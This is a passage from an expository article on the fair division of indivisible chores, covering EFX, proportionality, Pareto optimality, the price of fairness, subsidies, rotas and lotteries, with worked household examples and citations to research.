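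The smallest factor that a group can always achieve therefore lies between 1.1 and 2. When costs are not additive, it can be 2. *A Note on EFX Inapproximability for Chores* (Christoforidis, 2026) gives an example with 764 chores and 255 agents. Each agent sorts the chores into two kinds, and her cost for a bundle is the number of chores of whichever kind it has more of. No allocation achieves a factor below 2, and dividing the chores into 254 bundles of three and one of two achieves exactly 2.

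Small groups with additive costs are on firmer ground. With at most twice as many chores as agents, an exact EFX allocation always exists, and Qin and colleagues give a short method for finding one. If there are more chores than agents, then:

1. Going through the agents in reverse order, as many agents as there are surplus chores each reserve the remaining chore they mind least. This leaves exactly one chore per agent, and the group hands these out in any way.
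2. Going through the agents in the original order, each takes the bundle that she now finds lightest, gives its owner her own single chore in return, and adds the chore she reserved.

An agent's reserved chore is the mildest in her new bundle, because everything else in it was still available when she reserved. The rest of her bundle was the lightest bundle at that moment, and the other bundles can only grow. If a later agent takes her bundle, she gets a single chore and still meets EFX.

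For three agents this covers six chores, and *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* (Zhang, 2026) extends the guarantee to eight. Ana, Ben and Cem can therefore always reach EFX with up to eight chores. Whether three agents can always do so with more than eight remains open.

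## The fair share and efficiency

A proportional division can give people more work than necessary. Suppose Ana cleans the bathroom, Ben cooks and does the laundry, and Cem shops. Their burdens are 3, 3 and 4, all within the fair share of 4. If Ana and Cem swap chores, Ana's burden falls to 2 and Cem's stays at 4, because he minds the two chores equally.

Economists call a change like this a Pareto improvement. It lowers at least one agent's cost and raises nobody's. An allocation X is Pareto optimal, or PO, if it leaves no room for such an improvement, meaning that no allocation Y satisfies

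c_i(Y_i) ≤ c_i(X_i) for every agent i,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Four of the household's seven proportional allocations are PO. An allocation can be PO and very unfair. If Ben does all four chores, any change would burden Ana or Cem, who now have nothing to do.

A stricter version, fractional Pareto optimality (fPO), also rules out improvements that split chores. Suppose Ana shops and does the laundry, Ben cooks and Cem cleans the bathroom, at costs of 3, 2 and 4. No exchange of whole chores improves on this. But if Cem took over the laundry and Ana did a quarter of the bathroom, Cem's cost would stay at 4 and Ana's would fall to 2.75. Of the seven proportional allocations, only the envy-free one is fPO.

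### Improving a proportional division

A Pareto improvement keeps a proportional allocation proportional, because no agent's cost rises. Each improvement also lowers the total cost, so a sequence of improvements never repeats an allocation. Since there are only n^m allocations, the sequence must end, and it ends at an allocation that is PO. Any list of chores with a proportional allocation therefore has one that is also PO. The same proof works for unequal obligations, the minimax share and any other fixed limit on an agent's own cost.

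The proof doesn't extend to fPO, which also considers improvements that split a chore. Suppose three chores cost Ana 2, 5 and 3 and cost Ben 3, 5 and 2. Each fair share is 5, and the only proportional allocations of whole chores give one of them the second chore and the other the remaining two, so both bear 5. If they split the second chore evenly and each did the chore that costs them 2, both would bear 4.5.

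Envy-freeness can disappear in a single improvement, as it did when two agents traded goods. This list of chores follows an example in *The efficiency of fair division*, by Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| Cem | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If Ana does a and d, Ben does b and e, and Cem does c and f, each of them thinks that all three bundles carry a burden of 4, so nobody envies anybody. If instead Ana does d, e and f, Ben does c, and Cem does a and b, their burdens fall from 4 each to 0, 0.1 and 0, but Ben now envies Cem, whose chores would be no burden to him.

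Finding the next improvement can be hard, even for two agents. Aziz, Li and colleagues show this in *PROPX Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* using the Partition problem. Given whole numbers that add up to 2T, Ben has one chore for each number, which costs either agent that amount. Ana has a single chore that costs her T and would cost Ben slightly less. The only possible improvement is for Ben to take Ana's chore and give her chores that cost exactly T, which he can do only if the numbers split into two sets with equal sums.

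### Multipliers and pay

It is much easier to find a PO allocation from scratch. Choose a positive multiplier for each agent, multiply her costs by it, and give each chore to whoever then has the lowest figure. The result is fPO, because any improvement would lower the sum of the multiplied costs, which is already as low as possible. By a classical result in economics, every fPO allocation arises in this way from some set of multipliers. For the household's envy-free allocation, the multipliers can be 10 for Ana and 7 each for Ben and Cem:

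| | Cooking | Bathroom | Shopping | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana × 10 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben × 7 | 14 | 42 | 21 | 7 |
| Cem × 7 | 21 | 28 | 28 | 7 |

Ben cooks, Cem cleans the bathroom and Ana shops. Ben and Cem tie for the laundry, so either can do it.

The lowest figure in each column can serve as that chore's pay. An agent's multiplied cost then equals the pay for each chore she does and is at least the pay for every other chore. If Ana's pay without one of her chores is no more than Ben's pay, her cost without that chore is at most her cost for Ben's bundle. A group can therefore combine EF1 with fPO by finding multipliers that make everyone's pay equal up to one chore. In the household, the pay is 20 for Ana, 21 for Ben and 28 for Cem, who has only one chore.

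For years nobody could prove that such multipliers always exist. For goods, algorithms adjust prices step by step, and a quantity that keeps rising shows that they finish. With chores, a price change and a transfer can push that quantity in opposite directions. Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, settled the question by considering all possible multipliers at once:

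1. He first changes the costs very slightly, to limit how chores can tie.
2. An agent with a multiplier close to zero attracts nearly all the work, and so nearly all the pay. The lowest-paid agent is therefore always someone else. From this fact, a relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem yields multipliers under which each agent is the lowest paid in at least one of the tied allocations.
3. A step-by-step procedure then picks a tied allocation that is EF1.

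If the changes in the first step are small enough, the allocation is also EF1 and PO for the true costs. A further argument gives an allocation that is both EF1 and fPO, and the results hold for unequal obligations.

Since EF1 implies PROP1, an allocation that is both PROP1 and fPO always exists too. Simina Brânzei and Fedor Sandomirskiy had already proved this, and Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy found a fast method for computing such an allocation that also handles mixtures of goods and chores.

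### When PROPX and efficiency conflict

PROPX is harder to combine with efficiency, because an agent may leave out only her mildest chore. A Pareto improvement never raises her total, but it may give her a milder mildest chore, which shrinks her allowance. Aziz and colleagues give this example, with fair shares of 50:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 32 | 27 | 11 | 30 |
| Ben | 13 | 5 | 38 | 44 |

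If Ana does chores b and c and Ben does a and d, their costs are 38 and 57. This allocation is PROPX because Ben's cost without a, his mildest chore, would be 44, which is below his fair share of 50. The only Pareto improvement gives d to Ana and the other three chores to Ben, at costs of 30 and 56. Ben's mildest chore now costs him 5 instead of 13, so his cost without it would be 51, and the new allocation fails PROPX.

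Ana and Ben can do better by starting from a different allocation. If Ana does c and d and Ben does a and b, Ana bears 41 and Ben bears 18. This allocation is both proportional and PO. Every proportional allocation is PROPX, so PROPX and PO can conflict only on lists that have no proportional allocation.

PROPX and fPO can conflict even for two agents with equal obligations. Suppose three chores cost Ana 1, 7 and 2 and cost Ben 2, 7 and 1, as in an example from Aziz and colleagues. Each agent's fair share is 5, so under PROPX whoever does the middle chore can do nothing else, and the other does both small ones. If Ana does the middle chore, she could take over the first chore and hand Ben two sevenths of the middle one, which would cut her burden from 7 to 6 and leave his at 3.

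PO itself considers only reallocations of whole chores, and PROPX is always compatible with it for two agents with equal obligations and positive costs. The two are also compatible for any number of agents, even with unequal obligations, if every cost is one of two positive values. Chores of cost zero can make the strict form of PROPX incompatible with PO. Suppose each agent has one chore that has cost zero for her and a positive cost for everyone else. A PO allocation gives her that chore, and if she also does a very heavy one, she fails strict PROPX, as Ana did when she cooked and fed the cat.

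Aziz and Li showed in August 2026 that weighted PROPX and PO can conflict even when all costs are positive. In their smallest example Ana owes 0.3 of the work and Ben 0.7:

| | a | b | c | d | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 33 | 9.9 |
| Ben | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 24 | 16.8 |

Chores a, c and d each cost Ana more than her limit of 9.9. She can have at most one chore, because with two or more she would still have one of these after leaving out her mildest. If she has none, Ben's chores without his mildest cost him 23, which is above his limit of 16.8. If she has b, c or d, they cost him 17, which is still too much. If she has a, they cost him 12, which is within his limit. The only weighted PROPX allocation therefore gives a to Ana and the rest to Ben, at costs of 12 and 13.

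Both would be better off if Ana did b and d, bearing 11, and Ben did a and c, bearing 12. This allocation violates weighted PROPX because Ana would still bear 10 without b, 0.1 above her limit. Requiring weighted PROPX here therefore means choosing a division that is worse for both. The better division does satisfy weighted PROP1, since Ana would bear only 1 without d.

With three or more agents, obligations can be as close to equal as one likes and the conflict can still occur. Aziz and Li's general construction gives, for example, this list for obligations of 32%, 32% and 36%:

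| | a | b | c | d | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 101 | 3 | 98 | 98 | 300 | 96 |
| Ben | 101 | 98 | 3 | 98 | 300 | 96 |
| Cem | 37 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100 | 36 |

Ana and Ben can each have only one chore, so Cem has at least two. He can't do chore a and another, since a alone costs him 37, or three of the others, since two of them cost him 42. So he does two of the others, and Ana or Ben does a. Suppose Ana does. No one would be worse off, and Cem would be better off, if he did only a, Ana did b and d, which also cost her 101, and Ben did c, his favorite. But Ana would still bear 98 without b, so this allocation fails PROPX by two points out of 300.

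ChatGPT found the main counterexamples, and Aziz and Li simplified and checked them. The construction does not work when obligations are exactly equal, because some chores must cost less and less as the obligations approach equality. If costs are positive and there are no more chores than agents, an allocation that is both PROPX and PO always exists. It is still unknown whether one always exists for three or more agents with equal obligations, positive costs and more chores than agents. *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation* (2025) shows that modest payments are always enough to combine exact proportionality with PO.

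### EFX with two cost levels

For EFX the answer is known, and it is negative. He and Tao prove that for every n ≥ 4 there are lists on which no EFX allocation is PO, even though each chore costs each agent one of the same two positive amounts. Here is a list of theirs for four agents, with costs of 1 and 4:

| | 3 large chores | 3 red chores | 3 blue chores | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 4 each | 1 each | 4 each | 6.75 |
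| Agents 3 and 4 | 4 each | 4 each | 1 each | 6.75 |

One EFX allocation gives agents 1 and 2 a large and a red chore each, agent 3 a large and a blue chore, and agent 4 a red chore and two blue ones. Their costs are 5, 5, 5 and 6. If agent 4 swaps her red chore for agent 2's large one, her cost stays at 6, because both chores cost her 4, and agent 2's cost falls from 5 to 2. But the new allocation is not EFX, because agent 1 would still have a cost of 4 without her red chore, while agent 2's two red chores would cost agent 1 only 2.

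The same happens to every EFX allocation on this list. He and Tao first show that each agent must have at least one chore that costs her 4. If some agent had only that chore, EFX would limit each of the others to two chores, leaving two of the nine unassigned. So everyone has at least two chores and bears at least 5, and someone has at least three and bears at least 6. The group can always do better by giving an agent with three or more chores a burden of 6, two others 5 and the last one 2.

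The improved allocation is also proportional, since nobody bears more than 6.75. PROPX and PO are compatible on this list too, as they are whenever there are only two cost levels. The conflict comes from EFX, which rules out a light load for agent 2 even when nobody else would gain from her doing more.

When costs take only two levels, four is the smallest number of agents for which EFX and fPO can conflict. Garg, Murhekar and Qin (2022) proved in *New Algorithms for the Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* that an allocation satisfying both always exists for three such agents. With more varied costs, EFX and fPO can conflict even for two agents.

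### The price of fairness

PO rules out only allocations that could be changed to help someone without hurting anyone. A stricter measure of efficiency is the total burden, which is lowest when each chore goes to whoever minds it least. In the household, the lowest possible total is 8, with Ana doing the bathroom and the shopping and Ben cooking. Ana then bears at least 5, so the allocation is not proportional. The lowest total of any proportional allocation is 9, which is 9/8 of the minimum.

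The price of proportionality for n agents is the largest value this ratio can approach across all lists that have a proportional allocation. Researchers define the prices of other criteria in the same way. They first rescale each agent's costs to a total of 1, because otherwise an agent who reports tiny costs for every chore could make the ratio arbitrarily large.

If each agent's disutility for all the chores is normalized to 1, the price of proportionality is at most n. When the allocation with the lowest total disutility isn't proportional, some agent bears more than 1/n, so the total is more than 1/n. In a proportional allocation, each of the n agents bears at most 1/n, so the total is at most 1, which is less than n times the minimum.

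Caragiannis and colleagues show that for whole chores the price is exactly n. With two agents and totals of 100, their example looks like this:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 51 | 48 |
| Ben | 49 | 50 | 1 |

The allocation with the lowest total burden, 52, gives chore a to Ana and the rest to Ben. Ben bears 51, one point over his fair share. The only proportional allocation moves chore c to Ana, who minds it 48 times as much as Ben does, and the total rises to 99. The increase is large because the group must move a whole chore to correct a one-point excess, and the only chore it can move is much worse for Ana than for Ben.

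If chores are divisible, the group can move just enough work to bring Ben down to his share. For two agents the price is then only 9/8. For n agents it lies between (n + 1)²/(4n) and n, so it still grows in proportion to the size of the group. The price is high when one agent minds some job much less than everyone else does. Having her do all of it would keep the total burden low, but it would exceed her fair share, so people who hate the job have to do part of it.

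The price of proportionality rises again if everyone must have a single connected piece, as when gardeners each want to look after one area. Heydrich and van Stee's *Dividing Connected Chores Fairly* gives an example in which Ana dislikes only a thin strip in the middle of the garden and Ben minds every part equally. The division with the lowest total burden gives Ben the strip and everything on one side of it, slightly more than half of the garden. A proportional division has to cut the strip in half, which nearly doubles the total burden. If Ben could have separate pieces, he could do the strip and little else. For n agents, where n is more than two, Heydrich and van Stee showed that the price is between n/2 and n, and other researchers independently proved that it is n.

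If a group cares only about its worst-off member, requiring proportionality does not make the outcome worse. The division with the lowest maximum burden has a maximum no higher than that of any proportional division, so nobody in it bears more than 1/n and it is itself proportional.

Envy-freeness can have a far higher price, with no upper limit for three or more agents, either for whole chores or for connected pieces. In the example with six chores, the lowest total is 0.1. Any allocation with a total below 2 must give d, e and f to Ana and c to Ben, which leaves Cem with no chore that Ben minds, so Ben envies Cem. An envy-free allocation therefore has a total of at least 2, or 20 times the lowest. Replacing 0.1 with a small enough number makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

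Heydrich and van Stee trace the difference to idle agents, whom proportionality allows more readily than envy-freeness does. Under envy-freeness, an idle agent may have to take on work she hates because one other agent has a slight burden.

Relaxing envy-freeness doesn't remove the problem. Sun and colleagues found that the price for two agents is 5/4 for EF1 and 2 for EFX, but both are unlimited for three or more agents. These unlimited ratios exaggerate the loss, because they arise when the lowest total cost is close to zero. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?*, instead measure the difference between the fair total and the lowest total. They prove that EF1 never has to add more than one agent's cost for the whole list. The same limit applies to proportionality and envy-freeness whenever a group can achieve them, since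 the total is then no more than that amount.

Li and colleagues show that the price of PROPX with equal obligations is of order n. If the lowest possible total is at most 1/n, nobody can exceed her fair share in the cheapest allocation, so that allocation is proportional. Otherwise, bid-and-take gives a PROPX allocation with a total of at most 1, because each slot costs its taker no more than it would have cost the agent who takes the last slot, and the whole list costs that agent 1.

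The price can't be much lower in general. Suppose ten people share ten chores, and each person's costs add up to 100. Ana rates nine of the chores at 2 and the last at 82, and everyone else rates each chore at 10. The totals are:

| | Chores Ana does | Total burden |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest allocation | 9 | 28 |
| Cheapest PROPX allocation | 6 | 52 |
| Cheapest proportional allocation | 5 | 60 |

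With unequal obligations, the price of PROPX has no limit. Suppose three chores cost Ana 50, 50 and 0 and cost Ben 1, 1 and 98, and Ben owes only a ten-thousandth of the work. The allocation with the lowest total cost gives Ben the first two chores, for a total of 2. But his limit under PROPX is 0.01, so he can have only one chore, and Ana has to do at least one that costs her 50. The price is high because Ben minds the first two chores much less than Ana does but owes almost none of the work, and it grows as his costs for them and his obligation shrink. If all agents rank the chores in the same order, the price is finite but grows in proportion to the number of chores.

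## Reaching the exact share with payments, turns and lotteries

In the two-agent example, proportionality nearly doubled the total burden because Ben was one point over his fair share and a whole chore had to be reassigned to correct it. If the points are euros, Ana can pay Ben one euro instead. A group that cannot split its chores can still split money, take turns or draw lots.

### Sealed bids

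Bronisław Knaster's sealed-bid procedure, which dates from the Second World War, divides goods. In MacTutor's example, three heirs value a car at £9,000, £8,100 and £7,200. The highest bidder takes the car and puts two thirds of her bid, £6,000, into a pot. The others each take out a third of their own bids, £2,700 and £2,400, and all three split the remaining £900 equally. By their own valuations, each heir ends up £300 better off than with a third of the car.

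For a chore, the lowest bidder does the work and the others pay. Suppose clearing the cellar is worth €90 to Ana, €81 to Ben and €72 to Cem, in the sense that each would pay that much to avoid it. Their fair shares are €30, €27 and €24. Cem clears the cellar. Ana and Ben pay their fair shares into a pot, which then holds €57. Cem takes out €48, the amount that brings his burden of 72 down to 24. The three split the remaining €9 equally:

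| | Bid | Fair share | Money | Final burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 30 | pays 27 | 27 |
| Ben | 81 | 27 | pays 24 | 24 |
| Cem | 72 | 24 | receives 51 | 21 |

Everyone ends up €3 below their fair share. The pot never runs short, because what remains in it is the average bid minus the lowest bid, here €81 − €72 = €9. With several chores, the group can auction each one separately. If costs are additive, an agent who bears at most her fair share of each chore bears at most her fair share of the whole list.

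The result is proportional but not envy-free, because Ana pays €3 more than Ben for the same exemption. Splitting the lowest bid equally removes the envy. Ana and Ben then pay €24 each and Cem receives €48, so everyone bears €24. Cem would also bear €24 in either of the others' places, while Ana would bear 90 − 48 = €42 in his. But Cem now bears exactly his fair share, and Ana and Ben get all the gain from having the cheapest worker do the chore.

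*Fair Division of Household Chores* (Wiens, 2010), a student project, compared six payment schemes for ten housemates with ten chores and found that only the equal split was proportional, efficient and envy-free. Giving each chore to whoever asked least for it cost $12.50 in total, or $1.25 per person. Two of the housemates had fair shares of $2.05 and $7.15.

### False bids and empty pockets

In MacTutor's example everyone bids honestly, but a bidder who guesses the others' bids can do better by lying. If Ana bids 73 instead of 90, Cem still clears the cellar and she pays about €23.20 instead of €27. If Cem bids 80 instead of 72, he receives about €54.60 instead of €51.

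Ana and Cem are both taking a risk. If Ana lowers her bid to 71, she has to clear the cellar herself and bears about €41 after compensation. If Cem raises his to 82, Ben clears the cellar and Cem pays about €26, which is more than his fair share. An honest bidder never bears more than their fair share, whatever the others do. With an equal split of the lowest bid, only the lowest bidder can gain by lying, because the others' payments don't depend on their own bids.

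Payments are harder to use when someone has no cash. MacTutor notes that the heir who wins the car may not have the £5,700 she owes. The sums are smaller for a chore, since several people share the payment, but one person without money can still make a proportional outcome impossible. Suppose Ana has none. If Cem clears the cellar, he needs €48, and Ben can pay at most €27 without exceeding his fair share. If Ana clears it, she needs €60, and the other two can pay at most €51 together. If Ben clears it, he needs €54, and Cem can pay at most €24.

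Money also changes what the costs measure. Without payments, multiplying all of Ana's costs by ten makes no difference to the fairness test, but in an auction it can change who does the work. Someone short of money may offer to clear the cellar for €40 because he needs the money more than the others do, even if he minds the work just as much. A household that always accepts the lowest bid may leave its poorest member with most of the unpleasant work, even though everyone stays within their fair share as measured by their own bids.

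### Money from outside

When nobody in the group can be asked to pay, an outside party sometimes can. An employer who assigns night shifts, for example, can pay a bonus, or subsidy, to anyone whose shifts exceed her fair share. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice* (Alkan, Gale and Demange, 1991) considers tasks with compensation from a fixed budget. It shows that if the budget is large enough, some allocations are both efficient and envy-free, and that various criteria of justice each select one of them as best.

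Suppose no single chore costs any agent more than one dollar. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2023) later proved, in *One Quarter Each (on Average) Ensures Proportionality*, that a total of n/4 dollars is then always enough to bring each of the n agents to her fair share. Their allocation is PROP1 even before the payments.

When the number of people, n, is even, no sum smaller than n/4 dollars works for every list. Suppose ten people face five chores, and each chore costs whoever does it a dollar. The fair share is 50 cents. If five people do one chore each, they each need 50 cents, or $2.50 in total, and giving anyone two chores raises that total. For odd n the exact figure is (n² − 1)/(4n), which for three people is two thirds of a dollar.

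The proof is short when all agents have the same costs. The group hands out the chores from heaviest to lightest, giving each one to the agent with the lightest load so far. Suppose k agents end up above the fair share.

1. The loads average out to the fair share, so the total excess of these k agents equals the total amount by which the other n − k agents fall short of it.
2. Now take away the last chore of each of the k agents. All n agents are then at or below the fair share, and their shortfalls add up to the cost of the k chores taken away, which is at most k dollars.
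3. Each of the k agents had the lightest load just before her last chore, so her shortfall is at least as large as that of anyone in the other group.
4. The other n − k agents therefore have the smallest shortfalls, which together come to at most a fraction (n − k)/n of the k dollars.

The total payment is at most k(n − k)/n dollars, a bound that is largest, at n/4, when k is half of n. When costs differ, Wu and colleagues first sort each agent's costs into slots, as in the method for PROPX, then divide the chores fractionally and round the result so that each chore goes to one agent.

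The worst case can be far from typical. On the list of five jobs for moving out, the highest burden anyone gives a job is Ana's 14 points for the cellar, so the guarantee for three people is about 9.3 points. Bid-and-take gave Cem the cellar, a burden of 11 points for him, so he needs only 1 point to get back to his fair share of 10.

The subsidy bound for unequal obligations took longer to settle. The first bound for n agents was (n − 1)/2 dollars, and a later one was n/3 − 1/6. *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy* (Garg, Sharma and Wu, 2025) shows that a fast algorithm can find an allocation that meets the later bound and is also Pareto optimal. *Tight Subsidy Bounds for Weighted Proportional Allocation of Mixed Manna* (Garg, Sharma and Wu, September 2026) lowered the bound to n/4, the same as for equal obligations, even for lists that mix goods and chores.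 For ten agents, the three bounds are $4.50, about $3.17 and $2.50.

Envy-freeness can require payments of up to n − 1 dollars, or $9 for ten people. Suppose n agents must divide n − 1 chores, each of which costs every agent a dollar. At least one agent gets no chore, and the workers will envy her unless the employer pays them at least a dollar per chore. With three agents and two such chores, the employer must pay at least $2, compared with 67 cents for proportionality.

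The difference arises because proportionality ignores what other people receive, so paying Ana never gives Ben a complaint. Under envy-freeness, payments can build up along a chain. If Ben envies Cem by 60 cents, he needs 60 cents, and if Ana already envied Ben by 60 cents, she needs $1.20 once he is paid. *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) proves that there is always an allocation in which no agent needs more than one dollar, even if some people like a task that others dislike. At least one agent needs nothing, so the total is at most n − 1 dollars.

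An agent might also object that the subsidy belongs to everyone, so she should get a share of it. Garg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that if the test counts the money as part of what the group is dividing, proportionality with equal obligations also takes up to n − 1 dollars. The n/4 figure suits a bonus that compensates people for extra work, and the n − 1 figure suits a fund that belongs to the whole group.

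Payments can also deal with some non-additive costs. If a dozen errands depend on one trip into town, one flatmate can run them all for a dollar, leaving everyone equally well off. Sarkar and Sadhukhan (2026) proved in *Envy-Free Chore Allocation with Unit Subsidies under Negative Dichotomous Valuations* that a dollar per agent always suffices for envy-freeness when each additional chore costs an agent either a dollar or nothing, depending on what she already has to do. They mention a driver who can add a stop in a district she is already visiting. But they found cases with two agents in which every Pareto optimal allocation requires paying someone at least $2 to eliminate envy.

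### Taking turns

Flatmates can reach exact shares of weekly chores by taking turns, without payments. Suppose they make three fixed bundles: cooking, the bathroom, and shopping with laundry. Each week, every bundle passes to the next person. After three weeks Ana has done each bundle once, for a total burden of 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. Doing all the work for three weeks would be a burden of 36 to her, and a third of that is 12.

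The same argument works for any n. Over n weeks, agent i does each of the n bundles once, so her total cost is c_i(X_1) + … + c_i(X_n) = c_i(M). Her cost for all the chores of n weeks is n · c_i(M), so this is exactly her fair share. Nobody has to state any costs, so nobody can gain by misstating them. Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues point out in *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) that the rota is also envy-free, because everyone has done the same chores by the end.

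The rota is also wasteful, because it ignores differences in taste. If the flatmates keep their envy-free allocation for all three weeks, Ana bears 6, Ben 9 and Cem 12, whereas under the rota each bears 12. The rota is best treated as a fallback that each member can insist on while the group looks for a better schedule. A Pareto improvement on the rota never takes anyone above her fair share, so some schedule over n weeks is always both proportional and Pareto optimal.

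Envy-freeness and Pareto optimality can conflict even for repeated chores. In an example of the kind Igarashi and colleagues use, Ana, Ben and Cem divide two weekly chores over three weeks. The small chore costs everyone 1, and the big one costs Ana and Ben 3 and Cem 1. In the only envy-free schedules, everyone does each chore once, at costs of 4, 4 and 2. But if Cem swaps his week of the small chore for Ana's week of the big one, her cost falls to 2 and his stays at 2. Ben still bears 4, his fair share, but now envies Ana.

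Igarashi and colleagues show that if a group can choose the length of its schedule, there is always one that is envy-free and Pareto optimal overall and PROP1 in every week. Someone who would do a fraction of a chore instead does the whole chore in that fraction of the weeks. In the household with chores x and y, for example, Cem's share is a quarter of each chore, so over four weeks he does x once and y once, while Ana does x three times and Ben does y three times. Each bears a total burden of 12, or an average of 3 per week, and no chore is split.

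### What disturbs a rota

Taking turns gives each person their exact share only at the end of a full cycle. If the number of weeks is not a multiple of n, one very heavy chore is enough to rule out proportionality, because somebody has to do it more often than others. In the household, if Ana cooks in the first week and then moves out, she has borne a burden of 6, while her fair share for that week was 4. The flatmates could settle the difference with money when someone leaves.

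A group can also arrange its rota so that it is nearly fair at every point. Suppose six people share six daily chores, ranked from easiest to hardest, and each person moves to the next hardest chore every day, returning to the easiest after the hardest. One person then gets the fourth, fifth and sixth chores on the first three days. Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026) look for better orders in *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*. For example, everyone should have had at least one chore from the easier half after two days, and at least one from the easiest third and two from the easiest two thirds after three days. If conditions like these hold every day, the division of the work done so far is always PROP1, whatever the exact burden of each chore. They found suitable rotas for groups of up to eleven people, but no rota satisfies the full set of conditions for twelve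 people or for any group of more than 108. PROP1 may still be possible for larger groups, since the conditions are stricter than it requires.

Fairness is harder to achieve when the chores change over time. In *Closing Gaps in Temporal Fair Division for Chores*, Teh (2026) considers different chores that come up in a known order. The group must assign each chore when it comes up and can't reassign it later. Suppose Ana rates the burden of three chores at 3, 1 and 3, and Ben rates it at 1, 3 and 3. If Ana does the first and Ben the second, neither can fairly take the third. Whoever takes it bears a burden of 6, or 3 after leaving out one chore, but would rate the other person's chore at only 1. If Ben does the first and Ana the second, either can fairly take the third.

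With two agents, planning ahead like this can always keep the division of the work done so far EF1. With three or more agents, it can fail badly. Teh proves that for any factor, there is a list of nine chores for three agents on which every plan at some point violates EF1 by more than that factor, even though the whole list is known in advance.

The model ignores differences in skill because it counts only the burden of a chore on the person who does it. If Ben cooks badly, everyone gets a bad dinner one week in three under the rota, but this isn't part of anyone's cost function. Auctions have the same problem. Wiens calls assigning each chore to the cheapest worker the "Messy House Method", because the cheapest worker may also do the worst work. Hiring the most expensive worker for each chore would have cost her house $95 instead of $12.50 and put everyone above their fair share.

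### Drawing lots

When a chore comes up only once, the agents cannot take turns, and they may have no money for payments, but they can still draw lots. The simplest lottery picks one agent at random to do everything. Agent i then bears the full cost c_i(M) with probability 1/n and no cost otherwise, so her expected cost is exactly c_i(M)/n. Aziz, Bu and colleagues (2026) use this lottery in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* to show that fairness in expectation means little by itself, since no agent envies another before the draw but the one picked envies all the others afterwards.

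The loser's agreement to the draw is a good justification for giving her one small chore, but not a long list, because the group could have drawn lots without putting everything on one person. A one-in-three chance of doing 30 points of work also has the same expected cost as doing 10 points for certain, but someone who gets tired or dislikes risk would much prefer the 10.

A better lottery keeps the expected cost within the fair share and also limits how bad the outcome can be. For example, no proportional allocation exists for the five moving-out jobs. The flatmates can group the slots from bid-and-take into three packages (slot 1 alone, slots 2 and 5, and slots 3 and 4) and each draw one at random. They then pick real jobs in reverse order of the slots, as before.

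The packages would cost Ana 14, 8 and 8, an average of 10, and the averages for Ben and Cem are also 10. No job costs its owner more than her slot would have, so the expected costs can only be lower. Working through the six possible draws gives these results:

| | Fair share | One person does everything: expected / worst | Draw for slots: expected / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 / 30 | 9.8 / 14 |
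| Ben | 10 | 10 / 30 | 9.0 / 12 |
| Cem | 10 | 10 / 30 | 9.3 / 11 |

Whoever draws slot 1 clears the cellar and does nothing else, and the other two never do more than their fair shares. Every outcome is therefore PROPX, and before the draw nobody expects to do more than her fair share.

Aziz, Bu and colleagues show that a lottery can always be envy-free in expectation while every possible outcome is EF1, even when the items include both goods and chores. For unequal obligations, *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024) describes a lottery in which agent i receives each slot with probability s_i. Her expected cost is at most her weighted fair share, and she never bears more than twice her any-price share.

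*Best-of-Many-Worlds MMS Allocation for Chores with Sublinear Disposals* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2026) gives a lottery that keeps each agent's expected cost within her fair share and her cost in every outcome within 4/3 of her minimax share. The previous best factor was 8/5. A different lottery keeps every agent within her minimax share once one chore is left out, and all but a small fraction of a large group within it with nothing left out. The number of exceptions grows roughly like n^(3/4) for n agents, so the guarantee with nothing left out is useful only for large groups.

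Lotteries can also remove the incentive to lie, at least when each chore costs the same to everyone who minds it and nothing to the rest. If somebody doesn't mind a chore, the group gives it to such a person. It then divides the other chores into nearly equal bundles and draws lots for the bundles. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (2026) reports that a mechanism by Sun and Chen for such costs is proportional in expectation and PROP1 after the draw, and that no group of agents can lower its expected burdens by lying together. Lying alone doesn't help Ben, for example, because if he falsely claims to mind a chore, he may put it into the draw and get it anyway, and if he falsely claims not to mind one, he may have to do it.

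### In homes and in climate policy

USC Annenberg's *Cohabi*, a phone app, assigns roommates' chores at random every week. If everyone has the same chance of getting each chore, each person's expected burden is exactly the fair share, but their average burden approaches it slowly. Suppose the three flatmates drew their three bundles at random each week for 51 weeks. Ana's fair share would be 204 points, and her actual total would typically be about 10 points above or below that. With a rota, her total would be exactly 204.

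*Kajibuntan*, by Igarashi and Yokoyama, presents an app that helps couples divide chores. The partners enter their chores, how they feel about each one and who does what now. The app displays the current division and proposes others based on the theory of fair division. Couples are the easiest case in that theory, because proportionality and envy-freeness coincide for two people with additive costs. Starting from the current division suits people who want to adjust an arrangement rather than replace it.

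Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a much larger chore, and the philosopher Martino Traxler treated it as one in *Fair Chore Division for Climate Change*, which PhilArchive dates to 2002. Helm (1999), in *A Mechanism for the Fair Division of Climate Change Protection Burdens*, proposed a market-like scheme that divides a common resource and compensates participants with money. It is envy-free, leaves no participant worse off for taking part and limits how much each can gain, which proportionality does not do. Such a scheme requires governments to pay one another, and it has the same problem as the household in which Ana has no money, because the country that minds the work most may be unable to pay.
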